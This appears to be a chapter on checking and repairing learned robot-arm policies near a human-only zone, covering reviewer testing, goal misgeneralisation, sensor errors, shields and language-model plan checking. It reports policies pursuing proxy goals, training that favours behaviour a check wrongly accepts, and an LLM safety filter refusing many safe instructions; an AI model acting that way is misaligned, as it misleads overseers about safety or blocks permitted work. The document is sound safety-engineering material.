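4. **Record predictions before revealing the answer.** The reviewer writes down what the robot will do, including after a slip, and only then sees the policy's action.
5. **Test the reasons for refusals.** The engineer moves the zone or blocks the usual route in simulation and asks again.
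6. **Check any generated text by program.** The reviewer sees the tree's conditions and the network's actual action next to the sentences. A program compares every position, object and action mentioned in the text with the recorded state.

The reviewer's judgement matters most where a program has no correct answer to check against. Someone who knows the cell can notice that the requirement doesn't account for the 300 mm part, that operators sometimes reach in from another side, or that the model leaves out a common kind of slip.

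The engineer should also measure how well the reviewer finds faults. To do this, the engineer copies rules known to be safe several times and changes one action in each of half the copies. In the example cell, one altered copy might send the gripper south from (3,3) and another might send it west from (4,2). The reviewer judges all the copies in the same format as the real rules, without knowing how many are faulty.

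The engineer needs to know both the share of faulty copies rejected and the share of sound copies accepted. If half the copies are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything would still score 50 per cent on overall accuracy. The planted faults should resemble the ones that are hard to find. If they all lie on the normal route, the reviewer may find them all and still overlook (2,2). Some should appear only after a slip or take effect a move later.

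Small tests give only weak evidence of how well a reviewer detects faults. If a reviewer finds all of 10 planted faults, the lower 95 per cent confidence limit on their true detection rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74 per cent. To show a detection rate of at least 90 per cent with the same confidence, the reviewer must find 29 planted faults without a miss, and to show at least 95 per cent they must find 59. These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones.

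With both rates, the engineer can estimate how likely an approved policy is to be faulty. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 policies are faulty, and the reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the faulty ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones. The reviewer approves 40 faulty and 720 sound policies, so 5.3 per cent of the approved policies are faulty, compared with 10 per cent before the review. If the reviewer rejected 95 per cent of the faulty policies, the figure would be 0.7 per cent. A second reviewer helps less than one would calculate from these rates if both tend to stop at the first safe run, so the two should work separately and take the same test.

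## Why a policy that passed can still enter the zone

A faulty policy can pass because the requirement leaves out the part's overhang, because the surrogate disagrees with the policy in a few decisions (the T × e bound limits this risk), or because a reviewer misreads the rules. It can also pass without any of these errors. The log may not contain the slip, or the policy may avoid the zone only because of where the zone happens to be. A sensor may report the wrong position, or somebody may have retrained the policy since the check. With large models that work from camera images, it is unclear which facts the rules should mention.

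### A slip missing from the log

If the engineer records 1,000 cycles of the example cell, there is a 61 per cent chance that none contains the slip to (2,2). The recovered tree then matches all 9,000 recorded decisions and satisfies G ¬z, but it does not show the move east from (2,2). The only sign of the problem is low coverage, because the log contains only 9 of the 18 permitted cells.

A log of 10,000 cycles contains five slips on average and has a 0.7 per cent chance of containing none. The fault can still disappear when the engineer fits the tree, because five slips produce only 15 unusual decisions among 90,000. A tree that must have at least 20 records for each answer cannot give those 15 a separate answer.

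Clean cycles do limit how often the policy can enter the zone. After n of them, the entry rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, the same limit as for logged agreement between rules and policy. At a higher rate, the chance of so many clean cycles in a row would be less than 5 per cent. The last column of the table assumes 30 seconds per cycle:

| Clean cycles | Upper limit on the entry rate | Chance that the example policy gets this far | Running time |
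|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 (0.3%) | 61% | 8 hours |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 50 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.7% | 83 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | practically 0 | 104 days |

After 1,000 clean cycles, the upper limit on the entry rate is still six times the policy's real rate, and it holds only for the conditions of the trial. If a new supplier's parts are oily and the gripper slips once in 200 cycles, the entry rate rises to 0.5 per cent, above the limit from the clean cycles. Slips may also come in clusters, for instance when a gripper pad wears out, so a trial that used one new pad throughout gives little evidence about worn ones.

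Collecting more data of the same kind is therefore a slow remedy. A more accurate surrogate would not help, because it learns from the log, which contains nothing about (2,2). Placing the gripper at (2,2) in a simulator reveals the fault in one run.

In a larger workspace, where the engineer does not know which state to try, a program can search for it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated person to collide with a mobile robot that delivers parts in a factory. The robot's controller predicted where the person would walk, and in most of the tests a laser scanner could also stop the robot. The simulated person chose a walking speed and turning rate at each step and earned a reward for dangerous situations. Walking into a stationary robot did not count as a collision caused by the robot.

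With the better of two reward schemes, the trained person caused more collisions than a randomly walking one in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one case, the person learned to walk through a gap in the scanners' coverage, which was a real design flaw. But training did not reveal many more types of collision. With the scanner on, the trained person caused 5 to 8 of the 9 types, depending on the set-up, while the randomly walking one caused 5 to 7.

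The other scheme added up the reward for every moment spent near the moving robot, and it beat random walking in only 19 comparisons. Under such a scheme, the program can earn reward by staying close to the robot without colliding. The robot in this study used a conventional controller, but the method should also work on a learned policy because it does not need access to the controller's workings. In the example cell, the program would control the slips instead of a person's movements, and the engineer would have to restrict it to slips that can happen in practice.

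### Avoiding the zone by coincidence

The learned policy in the example receives only the gripper's cell as input. Its recovered rules and the expert rules both refer to coordinates, not to the zone. Suppose the factory moves the human-only zone to (3,3) and (3,4), which opens the direct route along row 1. The policy still takes the gripper up to row 3 and then east, so the gripper enters the zone at (3,3) in every normal cycle, which is 1,999 of 2,000 cycles. In the remaining cycle, the gripper slips at (2,3) and the old fault sends it east along row 2, outside the new zone.

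An engineer cannot tell from a log recorded before the zone was moved whether the policy responds to the zone or follows a fixed route. The rules "at (3,3), go east" and "if the zone is directly to the south, go east" fit the normal run equally well. If the engineer's predicates include the zone's position, the fitting program may return the second rule, and a reader would conclude that the policy steers around the zone. Testing with a moved zone corrects this mistake only if the new position blocks the usual route. With the zone at (1,4), the robot would take the same route whether or not the policy responds to the zone.

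The policy needs the zone's position as an input, and that position has to vary during training. More cycles with the zone in its old place do not help, and neither does a larger network with the same input.

Researchers call the general problem goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the policy keeps its skill but uses it for a goal other than the one its designer intended. When the zone moves, the robot in the example still delivers every part on time, but it carries the parts through the zone.

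Two 2022 papers, one by Langosco and colleagues and one by Shah and colleagues, introduced the term "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues modified several simple video games so that the intended goal and a proxy goal required the same behaviour throughout training. When they later separated the two goals, the agents still played competently but pursued the proxy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the two goals must conflict during training for a policy to learn the right one. In one task, a simulated mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of them. The threshold was also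 about 10 per cent in a task with keys and chests, and about 1 per cent in one where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

A policy that passed can still enter the zone because rare conflicts hardly affect the average reward. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1 and the intended goal and the proxy conflict in a share α of the training layouts, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average. Training usually stops when the policy's average reward is within some ε of the best possible, so if α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that has the wrong goal. For example, if the zone blocks the usual route in 1 of 100 training layouts, a policy that ignores the zone loses at most 0.01 on average. Similarly, the mistake at (2,2) lowers the average reward by at most 0.0005, because it affects only one cycle in 2,000.

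Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the layouts where the policy has the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it earned. In the corner task, this worked even when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1 per cent of the original mazes. The strongest version, which used exact regret values, worked in all three tasks even when conflicts made up only 1 in 100,000 of the original mazes.

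In practice an engineer has to estimate the regret, and with estimates the same version did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual layouts, because if the reward doesn't penalize entering the moved zone, a policy that ignores the zone has no regret for doing so.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined which features of a goal determine behaviour in new situations. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although training with a single goal object gave an agent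 no indication of which feature counted.

A camera-based robot trained with a yellow rectangle around the zone might likewise respond to the rectangle's shape, its color or something else in the image, and its normal runs would not show which. The agents in these studies approached objects in small mazes, so the percentages do not apply to an arm that has to avoid a region.

### Wrong readings from a sensor

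A check on recorded runs is only as reliable as the recorded states. Wan and colleagues note that a simulator gives the exact position of every object, whereas a real robot's perception system only estimates it.

Suppose a camera tracks the gripper, and somebody knocks the camera so that every position reads 110 mm too far north. When the gripper is at the centre of (1,2), it appears to be in (1,3). The learned policy and the expert rules both send it east from (1,3), so it moves to (2,2), which appears as (2,3), and then east again into the zone at (3,2). The log shows it at (3,3), so every check based on the log passes. There are signs of the error at the start of the run, when the robot seems to start in (1,2), and at the end, when it places the part one cell south of the target. Moving the gripper to a few marked points and comparing the readings would reveal the error before a run.

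A single wrong reading is harder to notice. If the gripper is at (1,2) but one reading places it at (1,3), the learned policy moves it to (2,2) and then, even though the later readings are correct, into the zone. The expert rules would take it back north. A model that includes the slip at (2,3) but assumes perfect sensors leaves out this second way of reaching the faulty cell.

The lenient requirement G ¬(z ∧ p), which lets the robot cross an empty zone, also depends on detecting people. Suppose a person is in the zone in 1 per cent of cycles and the sensor misses them 1 per cent of those times. A robot that crosses whenever the zone appears empty will then cross next to a person about once in 10,000 cycles. No violation will ever appear in the log, because its "person present" values come from the same sensor. The engineer can find such misses only with an independent record, such as a staged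 trial in which a dummy is in the zone at known times.

Another test is to corrupt the inputs on purpose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, did this with seven vision-language-action models in the simulated LIBERO suite. They applied 22 disturbances one at a time, each at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of undisturbed runs but only 40 to 63 per cent of disturbed ones. The table shows how much of its normal success rate a model kept:

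| Disturbance | Average of the seven models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view partly blocked | 33% | 23–44% |
| Errors in the reported gripper pose | 39% | 29–51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2–69% |
| Delayed actions | 48% | 42–59% |
| Distracting text in the instruction | 49% | 0.4–72% |

The order of the rows depends partly on how strong Chen and colleagues made each disturbance. A failed task also doesn't necessarily mean the robot entered a forbidden zone, since a robot that stops partway fails too. But the gripper pose result shows that wrong position data can disrupt a policy even when its camera images are perfect.

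Recording more cycles with the same faulty sensor only repeats its errors. A better perception model misses fewer people but usually still misses some. A second sensor helps most if it fails in different situations. Two cameras that each miss one person in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but a single box may hide a crouching person from both.

### A policy retrained after approval

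A check applies only to the network that the engineer checked. Suppose the factory retrains the policy for a new part, and the new network differs from the old one in only one of the 18 permitted cells, (3,3), where it picks south. The gripper then enters the zone in every cycle. It can still reach the target in 8 moves through (3,2) and (4,2), so the engineer would not detect the change from the success rate or the cycle time.

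The test is to compare the old and new networks in as many states as possible, review every difference and rerun the automatic checks. Clean cycles from the old network do not count towards the statistical limit for the new one unless the two agree in every state the robot can reach.

Retraining does not erase what the policy learned before. Most of Brown and Young's agents went through two stages of training, each with a different goal object. Features of the first goal still influenced their choices after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. When the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. If a factory moves the zone and retrains the policy, the policy could therefore keep some behaviour that suited the old layout.

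Two policies with the same test score can perform differently under disturbance, so replacing one with the other calls for a new check. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, two of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, both succeeded in 95 per cent of undisturbed runs but scored 57 and 50 per cent under disturbance. The tests covered each model together with the software that prepares its inputs and converts its outputs, so a change to that software also calls for a new check.

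Statistical safety margins can also stop being valid. Suppose a monitor predicts how close the gripper will come to the zone, and its error was below 40 mm in 95 per cent of the test runs. The engineer then subtracts 40 mm from every predicted distance, a method called conformal prediction. Wan and colleagues explain that the 95 per cent figure holds only if later runs come from the same source as the test runs. A retrained policy moves differently, so the engineer has to measure the errors again.

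The problem is worse if the engineer uses the check as a training signal, because training then favours behaviour that the check wrongly accepts. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training, using both the training check and other checks not used in training. Suppose violations per 1,000 runs fall from 20 to 2 when measured by the training check, but only from 20 to 14 when measured by the independent checks. Then only a third of the apparent improvement is confirmed. Researchers have studied this effect in language models, but Wan and colleagues found no comparable measurement for learned checks on robots.

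A retrained policy needs a new check even if it was trained on more data or uses a better model, which are often the reasons for retraining.

### Vision-language-action models

In the example cell, x and y describe the state completely. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and instructions, and there is no small, agreed set of predicates for describing them. One engineer might describe the scene by cells and another by the distances between objects, and they would recover different rules from the same model. A larger model or more training data does not solve this.

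Other models can write the predicates automatically, but someone still has to check that they describe the task. Wan and colleagues found that Code-as-Monitor, which generates predicates as program code, tests whether the code runs but not whether the predicates match the task's requirements.

Without agreed predicates, engineers have to rely largely on changing the scene and seeing what the robot does. The standard LIBERO test does little of this, because it repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in object positions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made larger changes and tested three models that had scored above 90 per cent on the standard test. When they moved an object, the gripper often went to where the object had been during training. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator, and the newer π0.5 failed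 beyond about 0.4. When the object was missing, a model still closed the gripper at the object's usual place. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

The collapse in performance to 0.0 per cent that *LIBERO-PRO* reports in its abstract describes the worst cases. Success rates were higher with recoloured objects and reworded instructions, and π0.5 still succeeded in 38 per cent of runs in one group of tasks with moved objects.

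Reaching for a remembered position is a serious fault near a human-only zone. If the zone covers a spot where a parts tray used to stand, a policy that reaches for the old position puts the gripper in the zone, even if the camera clearly shows the tray elsewhere.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Changing the layout lowered success by 15 to 61 percentage points. These changes included added objects, which several models handled well, and moved target objects, which caused much larger losses. Starting the arm in a different pose lowered success by 45 to 88 points. This change most resembles the slip in the example, because the robot has to continue from a position it rarely or never encountered in training.

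Fei and colleagues then trained one of the models, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate with a changed camera position rose from 56 to 93 per cent, but it improved much less with changed layouts and starting poses. The table compares these results with those of three newer models. MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), describes movements relative to the observed scene instead of in fixed room coordinates. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates ABot-M0, and the last row comes from *ΔWAM* (2026).

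| Model | Success with changed layout | Success with changed starting pose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69% | 22% |
| OpenVLA-OFT after training on varied scenes | 78% | 30% |
| MCF-Proto | 82% | 66% |
| ABot-M0 | 79% | 61% |
| ΔWAM | 58% | 96% |

ABot-M0 and ΔWAM succeeded in 97 and 98 per cent of runs in the original scenes. Better models have clearly reduced the problem with starting poses, but even the best one for changed layouts fails in almost one run in five. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports a drop of 21 points for its model under layout changes, which it attributes to object positions outside the training data. According to the paper, larger and more varied datasets should help, and the gain from 69 to 78 per cent in the table suggests that they do somewhat.

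Testing each change separately is not enough, because a robot that can handle a moved tray or poor light alone may still fail when both occur together. Fei and colleagues applied changes in pairs and found that OpenVLA-OFT generally did worse than its results for the single changes would predict.

The survey by Wan and colleagues concludes that there is "no free checker" for robot policies. Verdicts that take fewer resources and come earlier and more often tend to reveal less about the task. People can judge what the task requires, but their time is expensive. Written rules can give strong guarantees if their assumptions hold. A trained model can score many runs with little effort but may be wrong about situations unlike its training data. A policy's own confidence takes almost no effort to obtain, but it measures how familiar a situation seems, so a familiar-looking mistake can score well.

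This conclusion is a judgement about groups of methods, not a measured relationship. Wan and colleagues also state that, across benchmarks that score safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. Huang and colleagues' results were more mixed, since the more successful policies in LIBERO broke fewer safety rules.

A fixed human-only zone is also easier to check than most of the tasks in the survey. The joint angles determine where the gripper is, so a program can test G ¬z on every run without interpreting a camera image, even if nobody can explain the model's decisions. The program still needs the size of the load and the correct boundary of the zone. For a vision-language-action model, n runs without a violation give an upper limit of about 3/n on the probability of a violation per run, and that limit holds only for the layouts, parts and lighting in the trial.

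## Repairing the policy and stopping unsafe actions during operation

When a check finds a counterexample such as (2,2), the engineer can either change what the policy does there or block the unsafe move while the robot runs. Either way, the certified stop functions that keep the arm out of the zone must stay in place, because every remedy below relies on a model of the cell or on tests that cover only part of it.

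On a real arm, a counterexample is one point in a continuous space, and the network probably makes the same mistake at neighbouring points. The engineer should therefore first vary the counterexample to see how far the faulty region extends. In the example cell, correcting (2,2) also makes runs from (2,1) safe.

### Editing a tree and letting it drive the robot

An engineer cannot easily change one decision of a network without affecting others, because they all depend on the same weights. In a decision tree, each leaf sets the action only for the states that reach it. The 13-node tree matches the learned policy in all 18 permitted cells, and the engineer can change its action at (2,2) from "east" to "north". The tree then gives the same action everywhere in columns 1 and 2 below row 3, so two tests become unnecessary and the tree shrinks to 9 nodes.

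This edit does not make the robot safer while the network still controls the arm. If the tree replaces the network, the tree that the engineer checked also picks the robot's actions, so its fidelity to the network no longer matters. Even the 7-node tree from the log of normal runs would then keep the gripper out of the zone.

The engineer then repeats the earlier checks on the edited tree:

| Check | Learned policy | Edited tree |
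|---|---|---|
| One move from each of the 18 permitted cells | fail at (2,2) | pass |
| Complete runs from each of the 18 cells, no slips | fail from (2,1) and (2,2) | pass, all deliver the part |
| All cells reachable from (1,1), slip possible at (2,3) | fail after 5 moves | pass, 10 cells |
| Probability of entering the zone from (1,1) | 0.05% | 0 |
| Same action as the expert rules | 15 of 16 cells | 16 of 16 cells |

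The repair adds two moves to one cycle in 2,000. The comparison with the expert rules now leaves only (4,1) and (4,2) unresolved, which no expert rule covers. If the engineer decides the robot should stop there, the tree needs the same change and another round of checks.

These passes depend on the model. The tree would fail the check if the gripper could slip from (3,3) into (3,2), and the 300 mm part can still reach into the zone in every cycle.

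Replacing a network with a tree is harder outside a small grid. In *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) tried it with a wheeled robot that moves among pedestrians. They trained a network in simulation, extracted a tree with a version of VIPER and then edited the tree's outputs. The state had 213 features, most of which described where a laser scanner had detected obstacles in the last three time steps.

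One fault was that the robot sometimes froze. A program searched the tree for outputs that stopped the robot even though nothing nearby was moving, and replaced them with a turn away from the side with more obstacles. This changed 30 of the tree's 621 nodes, and the share of runs in which the robot froze fell from 28 per cent to 0.

Another fault was swerving from side to side. The program ran a tree 20 times in simulation, recorded which answers it used while the robot swerved and replaced them with slower movements. The method can also split an answer that covers both smooth and swerving states, so that only the faulty part changes. In a layout that none of the policies had seen in training, the results were as follows:

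| Policy | Runs with a crash | Runs with swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0% | 100% |
| Extracted tree | 67% | 95% |
| Edited tree | 4% | 6% |

The edit targeted swerving, but it also reduced the tree's crashes from 67 to 4 per cent of runs. Roth and colleagues consider the crashing resolved, although the network never crashed. Another edit stopped the robot from blocking a person's path but, as a side effect, nearly doubled the average length of its route. Roth and colleagues measured all this in test runs and did not prove any property of the edited trees.

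Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, rerun the tree after each simplification and accept the change only if a non-inferiority test shows that the new version's reward is not worse than the old one's by more than a set margin. In the example, going east from (2,2) lowers average reward by at most 0.0005, so a test of this kind could accept an edit that brings the fault back. The zone requirement therefore needs a separate test after every edit.

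### Retraining with expert rules as constraints

If no tree performs well enough, the engineer can retrain the network to follow expert rules. Corsi and colleagues did this with their wheeled robot, a Turtlebot3. Their three rules forbid turning back and forth on the spot, turning through more than 180 degrees, and turning at all when the target is straight ahead and the way is clear. During training, a small program for each rule follows the robot's actions and counts the violations. The training then maximises

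α × reward − Σ λₖ × (violations of rule k)

where the weight λₖ rises as long as the robot breaks rule k more often than a chosen limit allows. Such training can easily produce a robot that obeys the rules but rarely reaches its target. Corsi and colleagues therefore made α at least as large as all the rule weights together, and began adjusting the weights only after the robot had succeeded in more than 60 of its last 100 runs.

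Success rose from 87 to about 95 per cent, and the three kinds of violation, which had occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per run, almost disappeared. A verifier then searched 60 of the retrained networks for inputs that would make them break a rule:

| Rule | Violation found | Proved to comply | No verdict in 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turn of more than 180 degrees | 0 | 41 | 19 |
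| No turning when the way is clear | 9 | 34 | 17 |

This is an improvement over conventional training, where no network provably followed any rule. But more than a third of the retrained networks could still turn back and forth for some input, although they rarely did so in their runs.

None of these rules describes a forbidden zone, and a rule about rare states may have no effect on training. The learned policy in the example breaks the rule "if x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2, go north" an average of 0.0005 times per run. With a limit of 0.01 violations per run, the policy already complies, so the weight stays at zero. If one training run in ten starts at (2,2), the average rises to about 0.1 and the rule starts to affect training.

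Retraining can also make correct decisions wrong. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a method that intervenes more often where a driving policy is unsafe and mostly leaves it alone elsewhere. In a test on 1,708 scenarios, the method's repair rate was higher than the 45.5 per cent achieved by conventional retraining of the whole network.

### Computing a shield from a model

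Instead of changing the policy, the engineer can add a shield. Mazzi and colleagues built theirs from an expert's rule template, but engineers can also compute one from a model of the robot's surroundings. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where h is the number of steps considered and risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The shield permits actions with a risk of at most ε. The learned policy does not appear in the calculation, so the shield remains valid if somebody retrains the network.

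In the example cell, the five moves into the zone have a risk of 1 and all other moves have a risk of 0. The move east from (2,3) also has a risk of 0, because the robot can still go north if it slips to (2,2). At (2,2) the shield blocks east and leaves north, south and west. If the network ranks south second, the gripper moves to (2,1), the policy sends it back north to (2,2), and it moves between these two positions forever without entering the zone or delivering the part.

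*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that a robot with a shield may get stuck and never finish its task. In the example, the engineer can prevent this by having the shield substitute the expert's action, north. The engineer then needs to check the progress requirement F g on the policy and the shield together.

In some states no action is safe enough. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and the gripper at (3,3) could slip into the zone in 1 of 2,000 moves, whichever direction it tried. Every action there then has a risk of at least 0.0005. Rieder and colleagues' shield permits only the action with the lowest risk, while other shields trigger a fixed response such as braking. The shield also makes the gripper less likely to reach such a state. Moving east from (2,3) leads to (3,3) and so has a risk of about 0.0005, which means the shield blocks that move and the gripper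 must take the longer route along row 4.

Stopping is the usual fallback for robot arms, according to *X-Safe* (2026), which proposes moving the arm away from possible collisions instead. The method's guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the surroundings hardly move, which is not true of a person's hand.

A shield also needs the robot's true position. With the knocked camera from the earlier example, a gripper at (2,2) appears to be at (2,3), so the shield permits a move east that it should block. The shield should get the gripper's position from a source other than the camera, such as the arm's joint sensors.

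Engineers can also use a shield during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a grid with lava, agents trained with a shield committed few violations, while an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule. An agent trained with a shield has little experience of the moves the shield blocks, so it may be unsafe if the shield is removed.

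### Shielding only where verification failed

Checking every action can take a lot of computing time. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured this with agents moving around obstacles in a two-dimensional space. The five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In a further test, a shield prevented all collisions. It changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions but made computing take 31 to 40 times as long.

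Their method restricts the shield to regions where the policy may be unsafe:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and labels each one as probably safe or unsafe.
2. A solver checks the regions labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample in one, that region becomes unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. This makes it quicker to look up whether the robot is in one. The larger regions may include some safe states, which only means that the shield is active more often than necessary.
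4. While the robot runs, the shield is active only in the unsafe regions.

The shield was then active for 29 to 45 per cent of decisions, and computing time was 13 to 22 times that of the unshielded agent. The solver took about two hours per network, but it had to run only once for each. In a second task, where a robot navigated with its own sensors, computing time fell from 4.4 to 4.8 times that of the unshielded agent to 1.5 to 3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the solver in that task to save time, so only sampling supports the claim that the policy was safe where the shield was off. Near a human-only zone, an engineer who skips the solver should keep the shield on everywhere.

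In the example, the solver would find the policy's next move safe in 17 of the 18 permitted cells, and the shield would be active only at (2,2). Which cells need the shield depends on the network. If a retrained policy went south from (3,3), a shield limited to (2,2) would not stop it.

### A shield that people can read

A shield is often a large table of states and permitted actions, which is as hard to review as the network. Rieder and colleagues replace the table with a hierarchy of small trees. The first tree sorts states into four categories:

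- **Safe:** every action has a risk of at most ε.
- **Critical:** some actions exceed ε and others do not.
- **Dangerous:** the robot has not broken the requirement yet, but every action exceeds ε.
- **Unsafe:** the robot has already broken the requirement.

When someone asks about a critical or dangerous state, the program computes a second tree that shows which actions the shield permits there. For a blocked action, it can also produce a tree of what might happen next, assuming the robot always takes the safest action afterwards.

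The first tree for the example cell needs only two tests when the distance to the zone is a predicate. It classifies the two zone cells as unsafe, the five permitted cells next to them as critical and the other 13 as safe. The second tree permits every move from a critical cell except the one into the zone. If an operator asks why the shield blocked "east" at (2,2), the answer is that a single step east ends at (3,2), which is in the zone.

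These trees match the shield exactly in every state of the model. They show why the shield blocks an action, but not why the network picked it. The table gives the number of entries in the original shield and the number of nodes in the trees:

| Task | Shield as a table | Shield as one tree | First tree | Second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
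| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. The hierarchy helps most in the two tasks with variable speed, where a single tree would have over 100 nodes. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability only by tree size and leave a user study to future work. Siu and colleagues found that people judged specifications no more accurately from decision trees than from formulas, so a small tree may not help an operator decide whether the shield is correct.

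### Asking a language model for a safer action

A language model can suggest repairs for a model checker to test. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, trained a network to control a simulated cleaning robot and used the model checker Storm to find the decisions that led directly to a violation. For each one, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task, the state and the action. It explained the mistake and proposed another action, and Storm then recalculated the probability of a violation. As a baseline, they simply used the network's second choice:

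| Violation | Original policy | Language model's action | Network's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 60.3% | 40.6% | 66.0% |
| Charging wrongly | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Idling wrongly | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

The language model did better than the baseline only on energy use. A more specific task description reduced the probability of running out of energy to 26.5 per cent. Giving the language model the formal model instead of a description raised the probability of idling wrongly to 5 per cent. Gross and Spieker judged about three quarters of the 44 explanations they reviewed to be correct. Because Storm checks each repair, the engineer can reject a bad suggestion before the robot uses it.

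The method changes only the last decision before a violation. That is enough at (2,2), but not for an arm moving too fast to stop before the zone. When a state has only a few actions, a program can also calculate the risk of each one and choose the least risky, so the language model mainly contributes the explanation.

### Checking a language model's plan as it is written

In some robots, a language model writes the whole plan. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, check such plans while the model is still reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", their program pauses it, has it write out its plan so far and passes the plan to a formal checker. What happens next depends on the result:

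- If the plan is valid and reaches the goal, the program stops the model and uses the plan.
- If the plan is valid but incomplete, the model continues.
- If the plan breaks a rule, the model receives the checker's error message. If the same error occurs at three checks in a row, it also receives an instruction to rethink its strategy.

Stopping early helps because a model can discard a correct plan. In one group of problems, the largest model had already produced a valid plan in 84 per cent of the cases where its final plan was wrong. The table shows how often three sizes of model (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) produced a valid plan for 500 standard planning problems:

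| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Feedback after each complete plan | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Checks during writing | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

A classical planner with no language model solved all 500 problems. Xu and colleagues argue that language models are still useful when instructions are flexible and need interpreting, or when no such planner is available. In a household simulation, checks made while the 14B model was writing raised its success rate from 20 to 59 per cent.

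An invalid plan does no harm if the robot refuses to carry it out. But "unsafe" in the 500 problems mostly meant that an action was impossible, such as moving a block with another one on top, rather than dangerous to a person. The guarantee covers only the written task specification, and the problems contain no slips. In the example cell, the plan "north, north, east, east, east, east, south, south, place" would pass. If the gripper slips on the move from (2,3) and ends at (2,2), the plan's next step, "east", takes it into the zone. The robot must therefore check its position after every move and stop if it has left the planned route. Replanning would then take about two minutes if it matched the 32B model's average time per problem.

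A language model is a weaker checker than a formal program. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues' *SafePlan* (2025) had language models work through written safety criteria before accepting an instruction for a robot. In the most accurate version, the criteria reduced acceptance of unsafe instructions from 61 to 7 per cent, but also reduced acceptance of safe ones from 100 to 71 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 88 per cent, while refusing all 621 test instructions would have scored 80 per cent because most were unsafe.

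### Choosing a remedy and repeating the check

A tree is the best choice if it does the task as well as the network and a solver can check it against the requirement. The tree in the example cell meets both conditions. On a real arm, the engineer should first compare the tree with the network in simulation, including runs that start near the zone.

If the network has to stay, a shield is the next option, provided the engineer has a sound model of how the arm moves and a separate source for its position. The shield must also determine whether an action is safe before the arm moves. Retraining also makes sense if the shield intervenes often, because this slows the work and makes safety depend more heavily on the shield. Retraining alone is not enough near people unless a verifier can prove that the new network meets the requirement. Language models can propose repairs or plans, but these should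 be accepted only if they pass a formal check.

After any repair, the engineer should replay the counterexample and then repeat the full set of checks, since a correction in one state can cause a fault in another. The counterexample should stay in the test set permanently. Later changes also call for new checks:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| An answer in the tree that drives the robot | the search over all states, the comparison with the expert rules and the test of task success |
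| The network's weights | every check on the network, and the search for regions where the shield can be off |
| The zone, the part or the gripper | the requirement, the shield and every check based on them |
| The rate or kind of slips | the model, the shield's risk values and the probability of entering the zone |
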